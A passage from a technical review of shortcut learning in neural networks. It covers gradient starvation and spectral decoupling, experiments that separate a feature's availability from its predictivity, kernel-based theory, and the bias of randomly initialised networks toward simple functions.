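Pezeshki and colleagues also give an intuitive explanation. Halfway through training, a network can lower the loss on an example either by becoming more confident about a feature it has already learned or by learning a new one. The first option also raises the scores of all the other examples with that feature, which greatly increases the penalty. The second option avoids much of that increase.

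The equation is the same for every example, so every example ends with the same score m, which satisfies 1/(1 + e^m) = λm and is about 3.4 for λ = 0.01. Because the scores are equal, the final response to a feature depends on how consistently the feature agrees with the labels (the sum of its column in U) and no longer on its strength.

Spectral decoupling raised test accuracy to 100% on the linear dataset that violates the theorem's assumption. Puli and colleagues conclude that the starvation theory can't explain this success, and they attribute it to the equal scores instead. They prove that in this dataset, when there are more examples than input dimensions, a classifier can give every example the same score only if it uses the core feature alone. But equal scores also follow from the uncoupled equation, which holds even when the examples aren't nearly perpendicular. Their counterexample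 therefore weakens the two-feature theorem's explanation of why ordinary training fails more than it weakens the derivation of the penalty.

The penalty has limits even in theory. In the two-weight model, any loss that depends only on the score changes a and b in the ratio 5 to 1 for every example, so penalizing the logits does not change the balance between the features. The decomposition merges these two features into a single direction, and by the formal definition neither starves the other. An overparameterized network can also give all examples the same score by memorizing the exceptions, and Puli and colleagues acknowledge that equal scores then no longer determine a unique classifier.

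### The first experiments

Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to classify points in a plane, arranged in two interlocking crescents. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary along them. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a nearly vertical line could separate the classes with a narrow gap of 0.1. The network now separated them by horizontal position alone, and its boundary ran very close to some of the points. Spectral decoupling restored the curved boundary, but longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalization and a different optimizer did not.

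A boundary close to the training points should make a network easy to mislead with small changes to its input. When convolutional networks were tested on CIFAR-10 photographs with small disturbances designed to cause errors, spectral decoupling raised accuracy from 30.1% to 67.7%. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed (92.8% without the penalty and 92.9% with it). However, the method for finding the disturbances follows the network's gradients, which the penalty also changes, so part of the improvement may come from a less effective attack.

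An experiment on Colored MNIST pooled the two training sets and compared spectral decoupling with ordinary training and with invariant risk minimization, which requires each image to be labeled with the training set it came from.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.5% | 67.1% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.0% | 68.4% |
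| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The network trained with spectral decoupling still used colour. Pezeshki and colleagues tested it on blank images that kept only the colour, again reversed relative to training. It got 9.4% right, the same as the ordinary network, so both were following colour. But the ordinary network was completely confident in these answers and the network trained with spectral decoupling was not, so the digits could outweigh the colour when both were present.

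Colored MNIST isn't a clean test of starvation, because the optimal classifier for its training data follows colour. Training accuracy with spectral decoupling was 70%, whereas colour alone would give 85%. The penalty therefore restored a neglected feature, but it also made the network use colour less than the training data justified.

The choice of settings matters here too. Pezeshki and colleagues tuned every method on the test set, where the relation between colour and label is reversed. Someone who doesn't know how conditions will change can't do this. Through this tuning, they chose to switch on the penalty only at step 450. They present the result as a probe of how far one can control what a network learns. They also note that ordinary overfitting begins at about the same step, so one might be able to choose when to switch on the penalty without using the test set.

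Their last experiment used CelebA. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues proposed group DRO for such data. The method concentrates training on the group with the highest loss, so it needs a group label for every training image.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.61% | 40.35% |
| Spectral decoupling | 91.64% | 83.24% |
| Group DRO | 91.76% | 87.78% |

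Spectral decoupling thus more than doubled worst-group accuracy without using group labels in training. But for this experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues changed the penalty to pull logits towards a target value instead of zero, with a separate target and λ for each class. They chose these four numbers to maximize worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels on the images used for tuning.

### Later tests by other researchers

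Puli and colleagues tested spectral decoupling as one of several losses that keep the scores of different examples close together. They used CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments, a set of online comments labeled for toxicity, where the shortcut is the mention of a demographic group. They tuned every method twice, once with group labels on the validation data and once without. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over two runs.

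| Dataset | Ordinary, tuned with group labels | Spectral decoupling, tuned with group labels | Ordinary, tuned without | Spectral decoupling, tuned without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 72.8% | 81.4% | 57.5% | 70.3% |
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 80.5% | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 69.9% | 60.7% | 67.8% |

The method helped in all six comparisons, by 7 to 13 percentage points. That is far less than the 43-point gain in the original CelebA experiment, mainly because ordinary training did much better here. Puli and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for ordinary training, and on CelebA some combinations were more than 20 points better than others. They suggest that large values of both keep the scores from growing, much as the penalty does. Their CelebA baseline is uncertain, though, with a standard deviation of 9.4 points between the two runs.

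Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, compared seven methods using the same network and tuning procedure. For CelebA, they used the class-specific targets from Pezeshki and colleagues. Spectral decoupling had the highest accuracy averaged over the four groups, at 88.6%, compared with 88.5% for group DRO and 80.3% for ordinary training, but they ran each method only once.

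| CelebA group | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 95.9% | 88.0% | 90.9% |
| Non-blond men | 99.3% | 96.4% | 91.2% |
| Blond women | 83.3% | 96.6% | 92.1% |
| Blond men | 42.8% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

With spectral decoupling, the network predicted "blond" more often for all four groups, so accuracy rose for blond women and men and fell for non-blond women and men. If the network had only stopped using gender as a clue, it should not have labeled more non-blond women blond. Part of the gain for blond men therefore seems to come from a general shift in the threshold, perhaps because of the class-specific targets. The shift can't explain the whole gain, since the difference in accuracy between blond women and blond men also shrank, from 40.5 to 23.3 points.

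Shrestha and colleagues also built a harder dataset, Biased MNIST, with seven shortcuts at once. Each image is a grid of nine cells, one of which contains the digit to classify. The background colour, the digit's colour and position, and the shapes and textures around it are each paired with particular digits in 70% of the training images, but none of them predicts the digit in the test set. If the penalty generally helps networks learn neglected features, it should raise accuracy here, but accuracy was 41.3% with it and 42.0% without. The network trained with the penalty also relied slightly more on the distracting shapes. Its accuracy was 34 points higher on images where these matched the digit than on the others, compared with 30 points for ordinary training. A method that trains a second network on the examples that are hard for the first reached 56.6%, so higher accuracy was possible.

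The gain on questions about photographs was small (46.9% against 44.8%), again from a single run. Shrestha and colleagues point out that it isn't clear how to choose class-specific targets for tasks like this, which have more than a thousand possible answers.

Two studies of tissue images tested whether the penalty helps when the appearance of the slides changes. In *Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021), training on artificially varied images raised accuracy by almost 40 percentage points under the most severe change, and spectral decoupling added another 4.6. *Augment like there's no tomorrow* (2022) compared spectral decoupling with weight decay on slides whose staining varied. Switching to weight decay lowered AUC by up to 4 points with the strongest method of varying the training images, and by up to 25 points with two weaker methods.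 These results support spectral decoupling as a practical tool, with the largest benefit where the training images varied least. They are weaker evidence about starvation, because neither comparison identified a specific feature that the networks had neglected before and used afterwards.

### Starvation as protection against overfitting

Starvation may also be useful. Tachet des Combes and colleagues suggested from the start that it might help explain why large networks generalize so well, because a network that concentrates on the most frequent features has little signal left for learning the peculiarities of individual examples. Pezeshki and colleagues similarly conjecture that ignoring weaker features protects the network from overfitting if the strongest features also predict the label in new data, but they did not test this directly.

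Their own results are mixed on this point. The chosen penalty didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, which suggests that the networks had lost no important protection against overfitting, but larger penalties did reduce accuracy. On CelebA, average accuracy fell by 3 points. Some of that drop would be expected even without overfitting, because the shortcut helps on test data that resemble the training data.

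Whether starvation is harmful depends on what will change after training, which can't be determined from the training data alone. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate this with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can fit the book perfectly by following the arrows, and training then no longer pushes it to learn chess. In their view, the problem is that the network learns nothing else, not that it learns the arrows. Spectral decoupling is meant to make the network learn the other features too, without anyone having to identify the shortcut in advance.

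The protection is also incomplete because it works only on examples that the first feature already explains. Where that feature fails, the training signal stays strong and can lead the network to memorize examples, as happened when Shah and colleagues trained networks on slabs and a noisy linear feature.

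## Availability against predictivity: experiments that vary the two separately

Neither the experiment with brightened dogs and darkened cats nor the theory of gradient starvation separates a feature's predictivity from its availability. To separate them, experimenters need data in which they can vary how reliable a feature is independently of how easy it is to extract.

### What an untrained network already represents

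Even before training, a network with random weights preserves some features of its input better than others. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured this by training a linear classifier, called a decoder, to read a feature from the upper layers of an untrained network.

Hermann and Lampinen used images that each showed one of ten shapes, in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. In two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, colour was the easiest feature to decode before training, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained the networks on images in which two features both predicted the label perfectly. With colour and shape, colour was almost perfectly decodable from the trained AlexNet and shape much less so. With shape and texture, shape was easier to decode. In some layers, the less decodable feature was even harder to decode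 than before training, so learning one feature had partly erased the other.

The features thus had the same order before and after training, although this is based on only two pairs. That order does not hold for all images. Networks trained on ImageNet mostly follow texture when it conflicts with shape, but here the texture covered only the object, and the networks followed shape.

Both features in these pairs predicted the label perfectly. Hermann and Lampinen used lists of 32 zeros and ones to test whether a network would rely on an easier feature even when it was less reliable. A single linear layer can compute the easy feature from the first 16 entries. The hard feature, in the other 16, requires an exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. No linear layer can compute XOR. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often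 the easy feature matched it, from 50% to 100%.

A five-layer network relied on the hard feature when the easy one was barely predictive. By the time the easy feature was 80% predictive, the network relied more on it, even though the hard feature was still more reliable. Decoders could recover the easy feature from the last hidden layer even when it was useless for the task, but they could recover the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it.

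However, there were only 256 training examples. If a network can learn the XOR only imperfectly from so few, it may predict more accurately with an easy feature that is right 80% of the time than with a hard one that would be right 90% of the time if learned perfectly. The two features also differed in kind, so the experiment could not show how much easier a feature has to be before a network relies on it over a more predictive one.

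### Two features with separate controls

Hermann and colleagues built a dataset in which availability and predictivity are numbers that can be adjusted separately. They define availability as whatever makes a network use a feature more than its predictivity would justify. To avoid circularity, they name in advance two properties that should make a feature more available, then vary them and measure the effect.

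Each example starts from two numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. In the class with label y (+1 or −1), each number z follows a normal distribution with mean yμ and variance 1. Its sign therefore gives the correct label with probability Φ(μ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and this probability is the feature's predictivity. A μ of 1.28 gives 90%. Each number then multiplies its own random direction w in a space of 100 dimensions, and the network receives the sum

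x = α_s · z_s · w_s + α_c · z_c · w_c

The first way to raise a feature's availability is to amplify it by increasing α. The feature then varies over a wider range in the input but carries no more information about the label. The second way is to reduce nesting, the number of random nonlinear layers that Hermann and colleagues pass a feature through before adding it to the input. A network has to undo these layers to recover the feature, so having fewer of them makes the feature more available.

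In the main experiments, the core feature had a predictivity of 90%, and the two features had a correlation of 0.6 within each class. The standard network had eight layers of 128 ReLU units. The researchers trained it on 3,200 examples and recorded its decisions on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c. A classifier that follows only the shortcut gets a reliance score of +1 on this grid, and one that follows only the core feature gets −1. The shortcut bias is the network's score minus the optimal classifier's score.

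When both features were 90% predictive, the networks relied too heavily on the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they were also biased towards a shortcut that was less predictive than the core feature. Hermann and colleagues illustrate a case where the bias was 0.53, and describe such networks as preferring the less predictive feature.

A positive bias does not by itself show that the network prefers the shortcut. If the shortcut has a predictivity of 85%, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight, and its reliance score is about −0.67. A bias of 0.53 would then give the network a score of −0.14, which still slightly favors the core feature. If both features have a predictivity of 90%, the optimal score is 0, and the same bias would give the network a score of 0.53, a clear preference for the shortcut.

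Hermann and colleagues found that deeper networks were more biased toward a shortcut that was 85% predictive and 64 times as amplified as the core feature. When the two features were equally predictive and the shortcut was 32 times as amplified, networks with ReLU or tanh units were more biased than linear networks. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias, while linear networks stayed fairly close to the optimum.

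As expected, networks also relied too much on a shortcut with little nesting when the core feature was more deeply nested. This comparison is harder to interpret because the optimal classifier received the two original numbers, while the network received only the transformed ones. Some of the measured bias may simply reflect how hard it is to undo the transformation from a limited number of examples.

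These networks minimized squared error instead of cross-entropy. Squared error penalizes scores that overshoot their targets, so the scores don't keep growing as they do under cross-entropy. The bias therefore doesn't depend on that growth.

### Larger objects and weaker backgrounds

To test the idea on images, Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square at random positions and used their colours to encode the shortcut and the core feature. A ResNet-18 trained on these images became more biased towards the circle as its area grew from one to five times a base size of 400 pixels. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased towards it even when it was less predictive. Size probably works much like amplification, since a larger object takes up more of the feature map that a ResNet averages before its final layer.

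They also trained ResNet-18 networks on subsets of Waterbirds in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and varied how well the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on images in which bird and background agreed and fell on images in which they conflicted. The gap between these two accuracies was much wider than for the optimal classifier. A similar test on CelebA, with "attractive" as the label and smiling as the shortcut, showed the same pattern.

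The optimal classifier is a demanding standard here because it takes the bird and background in each image as given. The networks started from random weights and had to learn what a waterbird looks like from 1,200 photographs. The background is useful evidence for a network that often can't identify the bird, so part of the gap may come from the shortage of data.

Hermann and colleagues then enlarged the bird, removed parts of the background, turned the background grey, added noise to it or filtered out its fine detail, with at least 500 training runs for each type of change. Each change made the networks rely more on the bird when it conflicted with the background. The changes also affected a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet when the researchers trained only its last layer. Maps of the image regions that influenced the decision showed that a network relied mainly on the background when the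 bird size was 40% and mainly on the bird when it was 80%.

These changes separate availability from predictivity less neatly than amplification does. Enlarging the bird makes it easier to see but also hides part of the background. Noise and missing patches make water harder to tell from land, so the visible background predicts the label less well, even though the proportion of birds on each type of background stays the same. The Waterbirds results show that such changes can reduce reliance on a shortcut, but the evidence that availability matters when information is held fixed comes from the synthetic data.

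### What the kernel theory proves

Hermann and colleagues also conclude from a theoretical analysis that shortcut bias is an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures. They use the neural tangent kernel approximation for a very wide network with one hidden layer. Their main tool is the eigenfunction, a function that keeps its shape when averaged over the data using the kernel. Its eigenvalue is the factor by which this averaging scales it. In the approximation, a trained network's output is a combination of eigenfunctions.

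Hermann and colleagues make the calculation possible with two further simplifications. They shrink the spread of each class until practically all its examples are at the class mean, and they replace the kernel of a ReLU network with a quadratic function. A linear network then has one eigenfunction with a nonzero eigenvalue, and a ReLU network has two.

The two features have scales a₁ and a₂. To measure the network's sensitivity to feature 1, Hermann and colleagues multiply a₁ by a factor b₁ and calculate a new prediction function, keeping the old eigenfunctions. They compare the new function with the old one using a similarity γ that equals 1 when the two have the same shape. The sensitivity ζ₁ is a derivative of γ with respect to b₁, taken at b₁ = 1, and ζ₂ is defined the same way for feature 2.

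For a linear network, γ stays at 1, so all the derivatives are zero and neither feature has an advantage. For a ReLU network, the sensitivities to the two features are equal in size for the first eight derivatives. At the ninth they differ:

|ζ₁| − |ζ₂| = 5670 · (a₁a₂μ₁μ₂)⁸ · (a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²) / (a₁²μ₁² + a₂²μ₂²)⁹

The network favours the more available feature if that feature also has the larger product aμ, which means that (a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²)(a₁ − a₂) is positive. This always holds when the two features are equally predictive. When the more available feature is less predictive, it holds only if the feature's greater availability outweighs its lower predictivity in the product.

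If a shortcut has a predictivity of 85% and the core feature has 90%, their μ values are 1.04 and 1.28. The network should then favour the shortcut when the shortcut is more than 1.28/1.04, or about 1.24, times as available as the core feature. When the ratio is between 1 and 1.24, the network should favour the core feature. The table applies the same calculation to other shortcuts.

| Predictivity of the shortcut | μ | Ratio needed to beat a core feature with 90% |
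|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | 5.06 |
| 75% | 0.67 | 1.90 |
| 85% | 1.04 | 1.24 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 1.00 |

The experiments used far larger ratios, 64 for the test of depth and 32 for the test of activation functions. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which predicts only the direction of the bias. But the formula also implies that doubling the scale of one feature changes γ by less than one part in a million. In the example, the difference between the sensitivities peaks at a ratio of about 1.75 and is more than a billion times smaller at 64, whereas the measured bias was substantial at large ratios. The theorem therefore can't explain the size of the bias in the trained networks.

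The small-spread assumption causes a deeper problem, because μ determines predictivity only when the examples are spread around the class means. If they all sit at the means, the sign of either feature always gives the correct label, whatever its μ. Scale and μ then appear in the difference between sensitivities only as the product aμ, so the calculation no longer distinguishes a more predictive feature from a larger one. The trade-off in the table comes from interpreting μ as predictivity afterwards.

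Hermann and colleagues checked their approximations by fitting kernels to 50 examples. The direction of the bias was the same with the exact ReLU kernel, which supports the quadratic approximation. However, the spread in this check was 0.01 and the smallest class mean was 0.1, so both features were practically never wrong. The check did not test features that are right 85% or 90% of the time.

The result for linear networks is also weaker than it looks. Under the theory's assumptions, the function a linear network learns is proportional to

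a₁²μ₁ · z₁ + a₂²μ₂ · z₂

If two features are equally predictive and one is twice as large, the larger one gets four times the weight. That would register as a strong bias on the experiments' reliance score. The similarity γ does not detect it, because a single eigenfunction can't change its shape. Trained linear networks came close to the optimum because, with ordinary spread and enough examples, the linear function with the least squared error does not depend on the units of its inputs. If a feature doubles in size, its weight halves. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the nonlinear networks tested were biased, but the theorem adds little support for the claim that such a bias is inevitable.

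### Large groups and a kernel measure of availability

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, call the small-spread assumption "somewhat risky" because real examples are widely scattered. They study linear networks on data that form clusters, with larger clusters where the shortcut agrees with the label. Suppose the cluster means are perpendicular to one another, cluster k contains a share π_k of the data, and its mean lies at distance m_k from the origin. If v is the average variance within the clusters, training with squared error gives the direction of cluster k a weight of size

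w_k = π_k · m_k / (v + π_k · m_k²)

For example, with two equally common labels, a 95% shortcut produces majority clusters that each hold 47.5% of the data and minority clusters that each hold 2.5%. If both distances are 1 and there is no spread, both weights are 1 regardless of cluster size. With v = 1, the weights are 0.32 and 0.024, a ratio of 13. A linear network can therefore depend mainly on the majority clusters even after training has converged.

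Larger clusters also have larger eigenvalues, and the model learns the corresponding directions faster. In the example with v = 1, the eigenvalues are 1.475 and 1.025, so the difference in speed is modest compared with the difference in the final weights.

This finding is consistent with Hermann and colleagues' result that linear networks are near-optimal. The weights w_k describe the best linear fit to the training data, so this kind of reliance follows from the statistics of the data, and the shortcut bias measure excludes it.

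Lim and colleagues also apply their analysis to spectral decoupling, the penalty on logits. As the penalty grows, the relative weights under cross-entropy approach those under squared error, which still depend on cluster sizes. Penalizing the logits therefore can't remove this source of shortcut reliance, at least in a linear network.

For networks trained on images, they propose a direct measure of availability. Let g be a list of labels (+1 or −1) that a feature would assign to the training images, and K the matrix of kernel values for all pairs of images, calculated from the network as it currently is. The availability of g is

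A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² · ‖K‖)

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. The value is high if g lines up with the eigenvectors that have the largest eigenvalues, which are the directions in which the network's outputs currently change fastest. In a version of MNIST with a small patch in the corner as the shortcut, availability rose as the patch grew from 1 to 49 pixels, in line with the results for circles and squares.

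On Waterbirds and CelebA, Lim and colleagues built the shortcut label to match a trained network's test predictions, rather than using the background or gender alone. For example, they applied the label "waterbird" only to waterbirds on water. These labels had higher availability than the true ones, but it isn't surprising that a label copied from a network's behaviour fits that network's kernel. On Waterbirds with cross-entropy loss, the average difference in availability after 1,000 updates was 0.015, smaller than the reported spread of 0.045 over five runs. The differences were clearer with squared error and on the artificial datasets.

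Two further tests found problems with the measure. In one, Lim and colleagues made a shortcut agree with the true label more often, and its measured availability rose as well. The measure therefore does not separate ease of extraction from predictivity, which is what the concept of availability was meant to do. This may be partly because the kernel comes from a network in training, whose features adapt to the true labels and to anything correlated with them.

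The other problem appears when there are several shortcuts. Lim and colleagues shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40% and trained a ResNet-18 from random weights. The network first learned to classify every bird as a landbird, which is right for 78% of the training images, and only later learned to use the background. Throughout training, the background had lower availability than the true label, but the network's test predictions ended up closer to the background than to the label, so someone relying on the availability measure would have missed the background shortcut.

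Training conditions can also change how much a network relies on each feature. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on a version of Colored MNIST. The networks learned colour quickly, and the digit became dominant only later. Random noise in the images increased the bias towards colour, and smaller training batches reduced it. The effect of noise fits the idea of availability, since a network can average colour over many pixels but needs particular pixels to recognize a digit. Li and colleagues also derive the effect of batch size mathematically, but they assume that the network already contains separate parts for the shortcut and the core feature.

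### Pretraining and language models

Pretraining can reverse which feature is more available. Lim and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks to tell dogs from cats, using photographs in which 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. The network that started from random weights relied on colour, while the one pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many dogs and cats, relied mainly on the animal. By their measure, colour was more available in the first network, both early and late in training, and the animal was more available in the second. Availability therefore depends on the network as well as the feature, and a feature that is hard for an untrained network may be easy for a pretrained one.

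Research on language models had already reached a similar idea. Decoders can read many grammatical features from a pretrained model with high accuracy, but the same model often relies on superficial cues when researchers fine-tune it for a specific task. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked why a model would prefer a weak feature over a stronger one if its representations contain both.

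Lovering and colleagues hypothesize that two quantities predict whether a model will use a feature: its extractability, or how easily a decoder can read it after pretraining, and the evidence for it in the new task's data. These correspond to availability and predictivity, except that pretraining fixes extractability before the new task begins. The researchers conclude that extractability predicts when models rely on spurious cues after fine-tuning. This would explain why a decoder can find a grammatical feature that the model doesn't use. The model may instead use another feature that is easier to extract.

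### Low frequencies in images of texture

In images of tissue samples or fabrics, the useful information lies in fine, repeated patterns rather than in an object's outline. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, tested whether networks trained on such images rely instead on coarse features such as shading. They split each image into components from low to high frequency, removed some from both training and test images, and trained a new network each time. In a separate test, they removed one component at a time from the test images alone to see how much a trained network depended on it.

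ResNet-50 networks trained on complete images depended mainly on a few of the lowest frequencies. The lowest component alone contributed 28% of the accuracy on photographs of ground surfaces and 24% on images of colorectal tissue. Removing low frequencies before training improved the results by up to 10%, even on test images from the same source as the training images. Accuracy rose from 84% to 88% on colorectal tissue, but by only 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, where shape matters more.

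Low frequencies, like the noisy linear feature of Shah and colleagues, were an easy feature that lowered accuracy even though conditions were the same in training and testing. The networks could extract enough from the higher frequencies to do better, but did not while the low ones were present. The loss of accuracy was larger when conditions changed. Artificial fog, which mainly alters low frequencies, reduced the accuracy of the ordinary networks by as much as 70%, and removing low frequencies recovered up to 40%.

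Şirin and colleagues infer from these gains that the higher frequencies are more predictive, but they did not control predictivity directly, so other explanations are possible. Low frequencies may vary with lighting and camera in ways that encourage overfitting without forming a consistent shortcut. Removing them also amplified the remaining fine patterns, because low frequencies contain most of an image's energy and the researchers rescaled each reduced dataset to a standard mean and spread. In the synthetic data of Hermann and colleagues, a change of scale alone shifted what a network relied on.

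Pretrained models gave mixed results. On ground surfaces, removing low frequencies improved the accuracy of DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, by up to 1.5%, while the accuracy of the larger DINOv3 did not change at first. The accuracy of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, fell sharply. Şirin and colleagues interpret this drop as a heavy bias towards low frequencies. But they trained only a new final layer for these models, and the fixed layers had not been trained on images with missing frequencies, so accuracy would probably drop with or without a shortcut.

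A shortcut can depend on fine detail. When Hermann and colleagues filtered the high frequencies out of the backgrounds in their Waterbirds experiments, networks relied more on the bird, so fine detail had helped make the background easy to use.

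## Untrained networks and data compression: explanations that do not depend on gradient descent

According to the gradient starvation explanation, networks neglect harder features because gradient descent loses its training signal once an easy feature explains the examples. If gradient descent were the only cause, networks whose weights were set some other way would not prefer simple functions. Researchers can test this by choosing weights at random and checking which functions the untrained networks compute.

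### Simple functions fill most of the weight space

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, sampled up to ten billion random weight settings for a small ReLU network and counted how often each function appeared. The network had seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output, and all inputs and outputs were 0 or 1. Seven such inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions, and the network can compute almost all of them.

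Some functions appeared very often, although a sample of this size would almost certainly contain no function twice if all functions were equally likely. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), which is more than 1% for the most common one. If the same pattern holds for functions too rare to appear in the sample, probabilities vary by about 39 orders of magnitude.

All the common functions had short descriptions, as measured by Lempel-Ziv compression. A function's probability P(f) stayed below a limit that falls exponentially with its complexity K(f):

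P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the network. If a is 1, ten extra bits of description lower the limit by a factor of 1,024. The formula comes from a general theory of maps from inputs to outputs, which predicts what form a bias would take but doesn't prove that neural networks have one. The evidence that they do comes from the counts.

Such a bias could explain the MNIST-CIFAR results without appealing to gradients. Suppose we keep drawing random weights until a network classifies every training image correctly. A rule based on the digits would do this, and so would one based on the photographs. The chance of getting each rule is proportional to its share of the weight space, which is larger for the simpler rule.

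Trained networks need not produce each function with the same probability as randomly sampled ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this by comparing how often two variants of stochastic gradient descent found each function with how often random sampling would find it, which they estimated using an approximation for infinitely wide networks. The two frequencies agreed closely, with some scatter. The comparison excluded ordinary stochastic gradient descent because it did not reach zero training error on this task. The researchers describe the idea that training samples almost uniformly from the weights that fit the data as an assumption that needs much more work.

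Networks could also predict well because of some property other than their bias towards simple functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) addressed this possibility in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* by weakening the bias. Random tanh networks, unlike ReLU networks, compute more complex functions as the spread of their weights increases. They trained ten-layer tanh networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64. Networks with a weight spread of 1 made far fewer errors on simple target functions than networks with a spread of 8, but both did badly on very complex targets.

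The networks with the larger spread were still strongly biased toward simplicity, computing the simplest functions about 10^25 times as often as the average function. But the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. With a spread of 1, the bias cancels this growth, so a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. With a spread of 8, the bias is too weak to cancel it, and random networks mostly compute complex functions.

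Mingard and colleagues then predicted the complexity of trained networks from untrained ones:

P(K | training data) ∝ P(K) · (1 − ε(K))^m

P(K) is the probability that a random network has complexity K, ε(K) is the error of the best functions at that complexity, and m is the number of training examples. The prediction matched the main trends in 1,000 training runs, for several targets and training set sizes. The version published in 2025, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, reports broadly the same behaviour with other optimizers, loss functions and activation functions. The calculation was too large for MNIST and CIFAR-10, but a larger weight spread led to more errors on test images in those datasets too.

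These results leave much about training unexplained. Mingard and colleagues recorded each network when it first reached zero training error. Training with cross-entropy loss keeps raising the scores after that, but a function defined only by its predicted labels contains no information about scores or margins. Sampling also has no counterpart to the order in which gradient descent learns features. Mingard and colleagues accept that gradient descent may add biases of its own.

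Description length also can't account for every kind of availability. Amplifying a feature by a factor of 64 hardly changes the length of a program that uses it, yet Hermann and colleagues found that amplification alone made networks rely on a feature more. The share of weight space that a function occupies may explain this better, because a feature with 64 times the range typically has 64 times the effect on the output of a linear function with random weights.

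### Activation function, depth and weight scale

Not all neural networks are biased toward simple functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave many architectures random weights and evaluated each network on a regular grid of inputs. They measured the complexity of the resulting function by its average frequency, the average order of the polynomials needed to build it, and how well its outputs compress. The three measures agreed closely.

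| Component | Complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
| ReLU units | Low at any depth and weight scale |
| Smooth relatives of ReLU (GELU, Swish, SELU) | Low, rising slightly with depth and weight scale |
| Tanh, Gaussian or sine units | Rises steeply with depth and weight scale |
| More units per layer | No effect |
| Layer normalization (rescaling a layer's values to mean 0 and variance 1) | No longer depends on weight scale |
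| Residual connections (adding a layer's input to its output) | Low at any depth |
| Multiplying internal values together, as attention layers do | Rises, even with ReLU units |

ReLU networks are insensitive to weight scale because doubling the input of a ReLU unit only doubles its output, which makes the function steeper but adds no bends. By contrast, doubling the input of a sine unit makes it oscillate twice as fast.

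Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for low frequencies. Its output is a sum of sine waves, and its weights set the size and position of each wave. With random weights, it computes functions that look like white noise. Gradient descent can fit this network to training data, but Teney and colleagues call it practically useless because it does not generalize. Gradient descent on its own therefore doesn't guarantee simple solutions.

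Earlier work by Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They found that networks with randomly chosen weights generalize well if they happen to fit the training data. Teney and colleagues reproduced this with a standard network and a different loss function, but could not with the sine-wave network.

The biases of random networks also appeared after training. In one task, each input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on the remainder when their sum was divided by 10, 7 or 4. A smaller divisor makes the label change more often as the sum grows. ReLU networks fitted all three training sets but generalized only for the divisor 10. Some networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine units learned all three versions when the researchers multiplied the input to each unit by a suitable constant, called the prefactor. Harder versions needed a larger prefactor.

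Changing the prefactor also affected reliance on a shortcut. Teney and colleagues placed a band of colour beside each MNIST digit and trained networks to predict a number that rose with both the digit and the intensity of the colour. At test time, they randomized either the digit or the colour. Networks with a small prefactor relied on colour. As the prefactor rose, accuracy on the digits improved and then fell, so an intermediate level of complexity was best for learning the core feature.

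This experiment separates architecture from training less cleanly than it seems. Teney and colleagues used a prefactor instead of larger weights to avoid side effects on optimization. But a prefactor also multiplies the gradient of the weights in its layer, by the chain rule, so it changes how fast the network learns as well as which functions the network is biased toward.

In another test, the starting function mattered less than the architecture. Teney and colleagues started gradient descent from weights that already computed a complex function, in an architecture biased towards simple ones, and training did not end at a complex function. Similarly, the networks that Shah and colleagues first trained on slabs moved towards a linear feature once one was available. Gradient descent produced both changes, and random sampling can't explain the path it took.

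Language models inherit some of this bias. *Neural Redshift* reports that GPT-2 with random weights, prompted with one random token, produces sequences that are fairly easy to compress. Replacing its GELU units with ReLU made the sequences simpler, and tanh or sine units made them more complex. Attention increases complexity, while layer normalization and residual connections reduce it. Most of the paper's other evidence comes from small networks, and simple outputs from an untrained model are not direct evidence of a preference for one feature over another.

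### Which cues occupy the largest regions of low loss

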